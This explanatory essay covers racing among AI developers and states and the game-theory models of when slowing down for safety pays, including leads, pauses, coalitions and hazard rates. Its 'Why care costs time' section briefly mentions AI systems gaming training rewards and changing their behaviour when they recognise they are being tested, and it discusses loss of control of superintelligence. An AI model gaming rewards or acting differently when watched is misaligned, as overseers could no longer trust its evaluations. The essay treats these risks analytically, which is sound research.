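# Racing among AI developers and the choice to slow down for safety

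## The race, the lead and the choice to slow down

An AI race is a contest in which each AI developer gains from being ahead and can go faster by taking less care. Taking care mostly means doing the testing, security work and research that would keep a very capable system doing what people want. This work takes time, and a developer that does it may lose to one that doesn't. If enough developers skip it for fear of losing, they could all arrive at dangerous systems sooner than any of them would have chosen. That risk is why people ask which developers could slow down without losing, for how long, and what they would do with the time.

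### Who is racing

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta are among the best known. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown. The companies kept competing, and thezvi's *AI #196*, a Thanksgiving round-up of AI news, mentions two new OpenAI models and Google's Gemini Neon almost in passing.

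It is less clear than headlines suggest that countries are racing too. American politicians talk as if they are, and in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most mental work). But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that China is racing. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they point out that Washington has let Nvidia sell some of its powerful H200 chips to Chinese buyers, which a country in a race would be unlikely to do. They worry that talk of a race could start one if Beijing comes to believe that the United States is racing.

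*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a study of role-playing exercises, distinguishes races between companies, races between companies with state backing, and races directly between states. The distinction matters because a government can bind all the companies on its territory to the same rules, but no authority can do that to the United States and China.

### Why being first looks valuable

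The most obvious reason is money. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. Investors at that price are presumably paying mostly for future models.

A more unusual reason is recursive self-improvement, the point at which an AI system can train a more powerful successor without human help. A developer that reached this point a few months before its rivals might use its systems for its own research. Its small lead would then grow, whereas such a lead normally shrinks as rivals copy the leader's methods.

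States race for military advantage. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the claim that superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all mental tasks) would give the first state to own it a decisive military advantage over all others. For that to happen, the jump in capability would have to be sudden, because with gradual gains other states could build their own systems and keep up. The new system would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still retaliate can still deter an attack. Neither condition is obviously true. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect spies to steal the leader's secrets before the advantage is worth much. But states can still race for a decisive advantage that doesn't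 exist, as long as they believe it does.

### Why care costs time

Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Rendall and colleagues give three reasons why this is hard. Developers train systems by rewarding a proxy for the behaviour they want, and capable systems often find other ways to get the reward. The reward also depends on what a system does, not why it does it, so good behaviour in training may not carry over to use. Finally, frontier systems can often recognise when they are being tested, and sometimes change their behaviour in response.

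A developer can skip much of the work on these problems and still have something to sell. The safety tax is what it gives up if it does the work: speed, computing power or performance. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats safety as a tax on capability, because tests and staged releases slow progress while they reduce risk. The size of the tax surely varies. Some alignment work makes a product more useful, so the tax on it may be little or nothing on balance, whereas postponing a large training run sets a developer back by weeks. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 and, in *People must remain in control of the future*, described this as "a real competitive cost". This is the company's own account, and it appears in a statement arguing for shared standards under which caution would no longer put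 a developer at a disadvantage.

### Leads and pauses

A lead is the number of months by which one developer's capabilities are ahead of its nearest rival's. The leader can stop without falling behind for as long as the catch-up time, which is the number of months the rival would need to draw level. This may be longer or shorter than the lead. Suppose the leader passed the rival's present level four months ago. If the rival works at half the leader's speed, because it has fewer chips or weaker AI assistants, it needs eight months to catch up. If it can copy the leader's published methods, it may need only two. If it steals the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it catches up at once. The leader's ability to use its lead therefore depends partly on security. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the protection of model weights as a main reason for postponing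 a training run in November 2026, as Landymore (2026) reported in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Spending a lead means slowing or stopping capability work while still ahead and using the time for safety. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for racing on the grounds that a country well ahead could "cash in" part of its lead on alignment when the dangerous stage arrived. Rendall and colleagues are not persuaded, partly because the plan assumes that the leading country would want to spend its lead this way, and they see little sign of that in Washington.

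Pausing means stopping the work that raises frontier capabilities. A developer may keep its existing models in use and go on earning from them, which the blogger manton (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, found "pretty convenient" for a company already bringing in billions of dollars. In a redirected pause, the freed computing power and staff go to safety research. Anthropic's delay comes close to this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company put off pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, by at least six weeks. It had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety, security and compliance work, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. The pause was partial because smaller research runs continued. Pacing is looser still and means holding progress to a chosen rate without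 necessarily stopping.

A cautious coalition is a group of developers or states that agree to limit capability work for safety while others may stay outside. No coalition with binding limits has formed, though in 2026 state lawmakers called for the frontier companies to agree on a joint pacing framework (New York State Assembly, 2026). The catch-up time that matters to a coalition is that of the fastest developer outside it, which is why an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai treats the participation of both the United States and China as essential. A coalition may be able to leave out weaker developers for a while, but if it leaves out a strong one, its members may have no lead that would let them slow down without being overtaken.

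### One table, three games

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Once the payoffs are specified, it gives a clear answer about whether a developer that cares only about its own interests would ever agree to slow down. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose once between going slow and going fast. The numbers below are A's payoffs, on an arbitrary scale where higher is better. B's payoffs mirror A's.

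| A's choice | B's choice | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game | Slowing always pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast | Slow | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Slow | Fast | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fast | Fast | 1 | 1 | −1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by going fast whether B goes slow (4 instead of 3) or fast (1 instead of 0). The same is true for B, so both go fast and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had slowed down. Promises to slow down don't help, because each player gains by breaking them. Both going fast is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing its own strategy alone.

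Now suppose that a developer racing alone might well cause a disaster that strikes everyone, itself included. Winning the race is then worth less, and the 4 becomes a 2. The game is now an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma or a stag hunt. A now prefers to go slow if B goes slow, but still prefers to go fast if B goes fast, so slowing together and racing together are both equilibria. If A thinks B will slow with probability *p*, A can expect 3*p* from slowing and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing, so slowing is the better bet when *p* exceeds one half. Inspections that let each side see what the other is doing could be enough to get both to slow, whereas the prisoner's dilemma would also require a penalty for cheating.

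If the payoff for racing together falls to −1, each developer does better by slowing, whether its rival slows (3 against 2) or races (0 against −1), so neither needs a promise from the other. The second comparison depends on the assumption that being overtaken by a rival that races alone is less bad than racing alongside it. If the lone racer would be just as likely to destroy everyone, A gains no safety by holding back, and the 0 should fall too.

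Much of the dispute about slowing down is over whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* states the common view in its headline. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches the same result with a formula in which a country's security is its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. Alignment enters the formula only as a drag on growth, so every country cuts it to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a disaster that strikes both sides, and leaving it out more or less guarantees the conclusion. Katzke and Futerman include such a disaster and get a trust dilemma. They argue that anyone who believes superintelligence could defeat the great powers' armies must also believe that losing control of it would be ruinous for its maker. *GT-HarmBench* (2026),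 a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt.

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the decision to race depends heavily on what a government believes about its rival. The United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China builds one, which it considers equally bad whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares most about its own survival would then build, exposing everyone to a 10 percent risk. It would hold back if doing so lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent. The two governments could therefore agree on every technical fact about AI and still race because neither trusts the other to stop.

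A real race may not fit any of the three columns. The two sides may be unequal, and Roussel and colleagues find a region of their model where the leader does best to pause while the laggard does best to race. Racing may also be good for both sides. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two companies that both develop unsafely earn more each round than two that both develop safely. But unsafe choices also add to a company's risk of losing everything it has earned, and if that risk can build up to more than about 13 percent, the race as a whole becomes a dilemma. Anyone who thinks the danger is small enough will therefore see no dilemma. This work goes back to a 2013 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which teams choose how much safety to give up for speed.

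### Risk over time

A payoff table has no clock, and pauses are about time. Models that include it usually work with a hazard rate: the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. To convert a constant monthly hazard *h* into a probability over *n* months, multiply the chances of getting through each month and subtract the result from one, which gives 1 − (1 − *h*)ⁿ. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year comes to 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11 percent. (Simply adding up the months gives 12, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe can only happen in June if it didn't happen in May.)

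A total risk can also be converted into a monthly one. Roussel and colleagues assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. That is about 1.35 percent a month if spread over one year, or 0.45 percent a month over three years, though nobody has measured any such rate for AI.

A developer that slows down can lower its monthly risk without lowering its total risk. Suppose it halves the monthly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent but takes two years to get through a dangerous stage that would have taken one. The total risk is still about 11 percent. Slowing down helps only if something happens in the extra time, such as the development of better alignment methods, that makes the whole stage less dangerous. This is the argument for using a pause to do safety research, and it is why it matters whether that research can make real progress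 in a few months.

### What a decision to slow down depends on

Anyone advising a frontier developer on this needs answers to three questions.

1. What makes developers cut corners: the size of the prize, the closeness of the rival, ignorance of what the rival is doing, or something else?
2. What can a small lead buy, especially if AI systems do most of the safety research themselves?
3. When should a group of developers stop improving capabilities and move the effort to safety, given that stopping too early wastes the lead and stopping too late may be useless?

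The evidence is of very different kinds. Some is game theory, such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), and some comes from experiments in which people play simplified races, or language models do, as in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026). Other researchers run role-playing exercises, track how far apart the real companies are, or test whether AI systems can do alignment research. Strategic plans, policy proposals and numerical simulations also contribute, but they depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. Studies can measure how people behave in a game, or how far one company trails another this year, but no one can yet check any of these models against how a race to superintelligence ends, because no one has observed a completed one.

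## Game theory of a single choice between speed and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets developers choose any level of caution from none to total. Its model can therefore show how much caution a developer would give up and how that amount depends on its lead, which a game with only two options, slow and fast, cannot. Several later models of AI races build on this one, and its main result can be worked out by hand.

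Any number of teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, every team suffers a disaster.

A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival builds a safe AI. Enmity, *e*, is how much worse a team considers a rival's win than its own. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it regards a rival's safe AI as no better than a disaster. The teams choose their safety levels once, at the same time, and Armstrong and colleagues look for the equilibrium.

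Because safety is subtracted directly from a team's score, a lead in capability is measured in the same units as safety. A team with a lead of 0.2 can be up to 0.2 safer than its rival and still win. The model does not convert such a lead into months.

### What a leader can afford

Suppose that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader is ahead of the second team by *D* and has chosen safety *s*. To overtake, the second team must set its own safety just below *s* − *D*. It would then win, with an expected payoff of about *s* − *D*. If it lets the leader win instead, it can expect *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

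*s* − *D* ≤ *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* ≤ *D*/*e*.

The leader can choose a safety level of *D*/*e* without losing, or full safety if its lead *D* is at least as large as the enmity *e*. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. In equilibrium, the second team's safety is *D* lower than the leader's, so their scores are level and the leader would lose if it took any more care.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is 0.25, which means a 75 percent chance of disaster. The second team could win by dropping its safety to just under 0.05, but winning that way is worth no more to it than standing aside (0.25 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.05). If the leader chose a safety of 0.5, the second team would overtake, because it could win with a safety of just under 0.3, while standing aside would be worth only 0.1. Halving the enmity to 0.4 or doubling the lead to 0.4 would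 let the leader choose 0.5 without being overtaken.

Both teams would gain from a binding agreement on full safety. The leader would get 1 instead of 0.25, and the second team 0.2 instead of 0.05. But once the leader is at full safety, the second team can win with a safety level just under 0.8.

### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues also average over all the capabilities the teams might have, under three assumptions about what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 2.

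| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 5, the risk is 3 percent for two teams and about 1.3 percent for five. In that case only weak teams skimp on safety, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

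The same reasoning explains how information can make the race more dangerous. A team that knows only its own strength takes risks if it is weak, because it is probably behind, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When teams know each other's capabilities, even a very strong leader cuts corners if it has a close rival, and this happens much more often than every team being weak.

The paper's formulas don't always support the claim in its abstract that danger increases the more teams know about one another. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and μ at 1, the risk is 42 percent when each team knows both teams' capabilities and 56 percent when each knows only its own. The only benefit of ignorance that holds throughout is that of complete ignorance, where teams don't know any capabilities, not even their own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this fairly close to AI research in 2013,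 when organisations knew what resources they had but not which route would lead to AI. It fits less well for a company that can run its own model and its rivals' on the same tests.

### When a small advantage may not be enough

In the 2013 model the better score always wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They write *k* for a state's capability minus its safety, and give state *i*, racing against state *j*, a chance of winning of

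exp(*mk*ᵢ) / (exp(*mk*ᵢ) + exp(*mk*ⱼ)).

The number *m* measures how decisive the race is. If one state is ahead by 0.1 after subtracting safety, it wins 52 percent of the time when *m* is 1, 65 percent when *m* is 6 and over 99 percent when *m* is 50. As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model.

Decisive races are usually more dangerous because cutting corners on safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether it helps for states to know each other's strength. States that learn they are far apart compete less hard, while those that learn they are close cut safety sharply. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge is safer below *m* = 6 and private knowledge is safer above it.

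The paper illustrates this with four historical races. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. The United States built hurriedly, and in 1961 found that it had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. More openness might have prevented this race. The public launch of Sputnik instead encouraged a race by showing Washington that it had a close rival, and an American satellite followed within four months. These cases make the mechanism easier to picture, but they are weak evidence for it. Each was chosen to represent a different combination of a large or small gap with public or private knowledge, and building more missiles is not quite the same as building them carelessly.

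The history of the atomic bomb suggests that decisiveness may rise during a race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and spending then shifted towards speed. If AI development follows the same course, disclosure would help early on but be harmful near the end. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that *m* is hard to quantify, so their model can't be used to predict when disclosure would become harmful.

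Information may also be more useful when the teams can make a deal. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* extends the 2013 model with a clause under which firms pledge in advance to share very large profits. Sharing works somewhat like lower enmity, because it makes losing the race less bad for a firm. Firms are often more willing to join when they know everyone's capabilities, and those that joined before knowing this usually do not want to withdraw once they learn where they stand.

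### Splitting the industry among more firms

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which raises the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom". In the model, if the same total resources are spread over more firms, each firm puts a larger share into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe when it does.

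When the number of firms passes a certain threshold, each keeps racing even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In an account from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that this is rational because a firm that drops out still suffers the catastrophe if another firm causes one, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This would explain why executives warn of extinction while spending billions on the technology, even if they are sincere. It would also give them a selfish reason to ask for regulation that binds everyone.

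The effect of extra resources depends on the same threshold. More resources always bring AGI sooner, but with few firms they can also make it safer, since each firm can then increase both its speed and its safety. With many firms, more resources increase the danger. A cap on computing power could therefore backfire in a concentrated industry. The paper finds some promise in mergers and in a cautious public project. It also finds that a firm that can credibly commit to going slower may induce its rivals to slow down too.

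Armstrong and colleagues don't consider commitments, but their payoffs imply something similar. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and expects a payoff of 0.2. If it could bind itself publicly to full safety, the second team would overtake it with a safety level just under 0.9. The leader could expect about 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, so it would be better off losing the race. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the same promise would cut the chance of disaster from 75 to 20 percent, but the leader's own payoff would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, so it wouldn't make the promise.

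### Restraint out of self-interest

The 2013 model limits how bad a disaster can be, treating it as no worse for a team than losing to a rival it hates. Roussel and colleagues remove this limit. In their model, two states each choose between racing, with a safety level of 0.85, and pausing, with a safety level of 1. A safe win is worth 1, and a disaster causes a loss of *C*, which can be much larger than 1. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. Losing is as good as winning if *W* is 0, and the loser gets nothing if *W* is 1.

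Their chance of winning follows the same curve as in Emery-Xu and colleagues, with an uncertainty σ that is simply 1/*m*. When both states pause, the leader wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*D*/σ)).

With *D* and σ both equal to 1, the leader's chance of winning is about 73 percent. If the leader races while its rival pauses, the odds in its favour grow by a factor of exp(0.15/σ), which raises its chance to about 76 percent. Racing therefore gains the leader three percentage points but adds a 15 percent risk of ruining its victory. Even if the winner takes everything and a disaster does no harm beyond the loss of the prize, the leader's expected payoff is 0.73 from pausing and only 0.76 × 0.85, or 0.65, from racing. The laggard also does better to pause, and each state does better to pause even if the other races.

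These numbers strongly favor a pause because so much depends on luck. Roussel and colleagues' own charts set σ at 0.1 and 0.2. With two equally capable states and σ at 0.1, a state that races while its rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If the winner takes everything, a state will match a rival's pause only if *C* is above about 1.6, and will pause against a racing rival only if *C* is above about 8.9. Between these values the states are in a trust dilemma. Reducing *W* to 0.7 lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 5.9. The argument for restraint is therefore stronger when second place is tolerable, which depends partly on what the winner is expected to do to the loser.

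An unequal race can be worse than an equal one. With *D* at 0.2, σ at 0.1, *W* at 1 and *C* at 2, the leader does best to pause whatever the laggard does. But its pause raises a racing laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, so the laggard races.

The model also uses "pause" in an unusual sense, since a state that pauses can still win the race, and if both pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, but with no risk. This is closer to a slow, perfectly safe race than to a moratorium. The model assumes that enough care removes the danger, and a developer deciding whether to slow down would most want to know if that is true.

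Katzke and Futerman reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They argue that a rival nuclear power about to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack data centres and chip factories first, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. The rival might hold back if it could steal the leader's work, but then the leader would have no lead to protect. It might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spend on safety. Rendall and colleagues also worry about war, and think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate into one.

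A state that avoids war still risks losing control of its AI system. The sudden jump in capability behind a decisive advantage would leave little time to find out whether existing methods of control still work. If the state did keep control, whoever ran the system could dominate their own country as easily as foreign ones, so an American project meant to defend democracy might end it.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with a payoff of 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 for each if both race. Their table probably swaps the other two payoffs, 2 and 0. As printed, a state gets 2 for holding back alone and 0 for racing alone, so it should hold back whatever its rival does, which contradicts their text. With the two numbers exchanged, holding back has the higher expected payoff for a state that thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same,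 whereas the assurance game described earlier required better than even odds. This is why they think inspections could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

But the payoffs of 10 and 2 are assumptions. They fit a state whose main goal is survival, which is how Katzke and Futerman model states. A government that wanted to dominate its rivals might value winning alone more than mutual restraint, and it would then face a prisoner's dilemma again.

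### Whether leaders believe in the danger

Governments and companies act on the risk they perceive. Someone who thinks that superintelligence is far off, or that engineers will keep it under control, has no reason to treat the race as a trust dilemma. The post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom and see how the game depends on them.

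The model of Roussel and colleagues shows how much these estimates matter. In the earlier case of two equal states, with σ at 0.1 and a winner who takes everything, a government that puts the risk of racing at 15 percent will match a rival's pause if it thinks disaster is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it puts the risk at 1 percent, and racing brings the same gain in speed, disaster has to be about 38 times as bad. Some people would say that human extinction is far worse than that, but a government thinking about the next election may not give it that much weight.

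Roussel and colleagues recognise that perception is decisive, and argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which drew over 30,000 signatures, the declaration on frontier AI that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park, and the safety institutes that several governments founded afterwards. I would expect such steps from a worried government, but also from a mildly interested one, because none of them required anybody to stop a training run. Roussel and colleagues also report that, shortly after a 2025 statement called for a ban on superintelligence, Alibaba's chief executive announced a plan to build it, with more than $53 billion of investment.

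Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, weigh the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks, including loss of control and war between great powers. Their model suggests that incentives will continue to favour faster development. The Chinese government's beliefs are even harder to establish. A report from the think tank CNAS (2026) examines whether China is pursuing AGI at all or mainly promoting the use of less capable systems.

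Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of such a powerful system would ruin its maker, but this only partly answers the sceptic. It establishes how bad the outcome would be, and they take no position on how likely it is. Their argument shows that enthusiasts for a race ought to be worried but gives no evidence that they are. If Dziuda and her co-authors are right, persuading everyone of the danger would still not stop the race in a crowded industry, because firms there race even though they expect racing to leave them worse off.

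### One winner, one decision, one price for safety

All these results assume that the race ends when somebody wins. Roussel and colleagues point out that the loser might still build its own system, with its own chance of disaster. In the earlier example, the leader's safety was 0.25 and the second team's was 0.05. If both built their systems at those levels and the risks were independent, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall to a little over 1 percent. Emery-Xu and colleagues examine a milder version, in which overall safety is a weighted average of the winner's and loser's safety levels. The more the loser's level counts, the less care both states take, because each benefits less from its own precautions.

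The prize may not last either. Another report from RAND distinguishes temporary technological leads from those that economic feedback makes durable, and warns against overreacting to the temporary ones. If rivals usually catch up, *W* is small and developers have less reason to cut corners to win.

The teams also choose only once. A real developer can start carelessly and become careful when its systems start to look dangerous, or do the reverse when a rival catches up. Some conclusions change in models where time passes. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop, and each may wait for the others to stop first if it can't reliably observe whether they have. Emery-Xu and colleagues also cite a model by Stafford and others in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This contradicts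 the 2013 formula, in which a larger lead never makes the leader less safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which analyses when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe, finds that a moderately hostile or not very capable laggard waits to deploy until it has caught up.

The assumption about how much capability a team gives up for safety may matter most for a developer hoping to do safety research quickly. In the 2013 model, each unit of safety reduces capability by one unit. If it instead reduces capability by *q* units, the second team must cut its safety by *D*/*q* to overtake, and the same derivation as before gives *D*/(*qe*) as the safety level the leader can maintain. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, halving *q* from 1 to 0.5 raises this level from 0.25 to 0.5, as doubling the lead would. The leader doesn't need to keep the improved safety method secret to get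 this benefit, because the calculation applies the lower *q* to both teams.

Safety can also cost or earn a firm money without affecting its place in the race. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes firms that sell competing AI products and choose how much to produce. Accidents grow in proportion to the tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) used in production, and safety is part of the cost of each unit sold. A firm in this market pays for its accidents as they happen, so it has some reason to prevent them even if it doesn't care about anyone else. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* goes further, with a simple model in which competition increases safety. Its author calls some of the model's assumptions unrealistic and removes them in a second model. Commercial pressure also guards better against frequent small failures, which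 customers notice, than against a single catastrophe that no customers would survive.

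## Game theory of races in which developers can slow down and resume

A developer that sets its level of caution permanently cannot reward a rival for slowing down or punish it for speeding up. Real developers see each other's releases and can change how cautious they are within weeks. Two firms could therefore slow down without a contract, each staying slow only as long as the other does. They would also have a reason to hide their progress.

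*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a September 2026 paper by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examines when two firms that care only about profit would slow AI development to a safe pace. Its results are theorems, and none of its quantities comes from data on real companies.

### Two firms and a moving threshold

At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a firm that races for a year gains one unit. A firm that pauses keeps its capability and can resume at any time.

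Safety is a threshold on the same scale, set at the highest capability that current alignment methods and institutions can handle. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. Firms at full speed advance faster than the threshold, but they can stay level with it by holding their speed to *g*, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

There is no hazard while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face the same hazard of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The hazard depends on how far the frontier is above the threshold, not on how fast the frontier is moving. A pause above the threshold therefore leaves the hazard in place until the threshold catches up, because the existing models are still too capable for the existing safety methods.

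A firm with capability *A*ᵢ whose rival has *A*ⱼ earns profits at the rate exp(α*A*ᵢ − β*A*ⱼ), where α is larger than β. The firm's profits grow at rate α if only it advances at full speed, shrink at rate β if only its rival does, and grow at rate α − β if both do. Development is free, so a firm's only reasons to slow down are the hazard and its rival's reaction.

### When pacing is worth more than racing

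Suppose both firms start at the threshold, and the hazard above it is a constant λ. A stream of profits that starts at 1 a year, grows at rate *x* and loses value at a discount rate *r* is worth 1/(*r* − *x*). If both firms pace forever, profits grow at *g*(α − β) and there is no hazard, so pacing is worth

*P* = 1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β)).

If both race forever, profits grow at α − β, but each year's profits arrive only if the firms have survived that long. The hazard works like extra discounting, and racing is worth

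*R* = 1 / (*r* − (α − β) + λ).

Pacing is at least as good when λ ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β). The right-hand side is the profit growth the firms give up by slowing from full speed to *g*.

With *r* = 0.3, α − β = 0.2 and *g* = 0.5, the boundary between racing and pacing is a hazard of 0.1 a year. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing is worth 5 times the current year's profit and racing is worth 4 times. At 0.05, racing is worth 6.7 times the current year's profit, and both firms do better to race even though the chance of disaster within ten years is about 39 percent. They accept this risk because a disaster costs them only their own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also counted society's losses would pace more readily.

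### Racing and pacing can both be stable

Even if both firms would be better off if both slowed down, neither can achieve this by slowing down alone. Suppose α is 0.4, β is 0.2, and *g* is 0.5. A firm that slows to *g* loses (1 − *g*)α, or 0.2, in profit growth. If its rival slows too, the firm regains (1 − *g*)β, or 0.1, because the rival's progress now hurts it less. The difference between slowing alone and slowing together separates the two cutoffs in the paper's main theorem.

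| Hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Below 0.1 | Racing |
| From there to (1 − *g*)α | 0.1 to 0.2 | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Above 0.2 | Pacing |

"Racing" means going at full speed from every position. "Pacing" is a more detailed strategy that also specifies what firms do when they are behind or already above the threshold. If the hazard grows with distance, the same cutoffs apply to the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value as the growing hazard does.

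In the middle range, the leader's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose the leader is at the threshold with a lead of half a unit, the hazard is 0.15, and the leader slows to *g* while its rival races. The rival draws level after a year. The leader's slowdown is worth 4.57 if the rival then slows down too, and 3.83 if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to start racing again. Racing from the start is worth 4, so the leader should slow down now only if it expects the rival to slow down a year later.

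For hazards above the upper cutoff, racing fails because a firm with a lead controls the frontier and gains from spending time at the threshold, even against a rival that never slows. This result is less reassuring when a firm is level with such a rival, because if the firm slows, the rival still advances the frontier and the danger is the same.

### When a leader waits, and when it is too late

Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races until it catches up. When firms are level, they pace at the threshold, pause if they are a little above it, and race forever if they are far above it.

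In the example, level firms that have raced past the threshold for more than about a year would refuse to pause, even if each could be sure that the other would. While they wait for the threshold to catch up, they earn flat profits and still face the hazard of 0.15. A wait of *T* years is worth 2.22 + 2.78 exp(−0.45*T*), which falls to 4, the value of racing, when *T* is about one year. Racing firms move away from the threshold by half a unit a year, and the threshold rises at the same speed, so each year of racing past it adds a year to the wait.

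A large lead can also make a leader less willing to slow down. At a hazard of 0.15, a leader at the threshold lets its rival catch up only if its lead is below about 1.5 units, or a year and a half of full-speed work. With a longer lead, the rival's restraint would come too late to make waiting worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold paces regardless of its lead. The 2013 model of Armstrong and colleagues differs because a leader there can always use a larger lead to be safer.

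If the hazard is constant, the leader either slows down immediately or never does. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises with distance above the threshold, the first steps beyond it carry little risk. The leader may then race to some distance above the threshold, stop there, and wait until the threshold or its rival catches up. Until it stops, an outsider could not distinguish it from a leader that intends to race forever.

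### Threats, and limits on the risk of disaster

Firms can also react to a rival's past actions, for instance by pacing until either firm races and then racing forever. Fudenberg and Koh show that this threat can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing at every later point. The result holds for many profit functions besides the exponential one, but it requires that the hazard never exceed (1 − *g*)α. Above that level, a firm might not want to carry out the threat.

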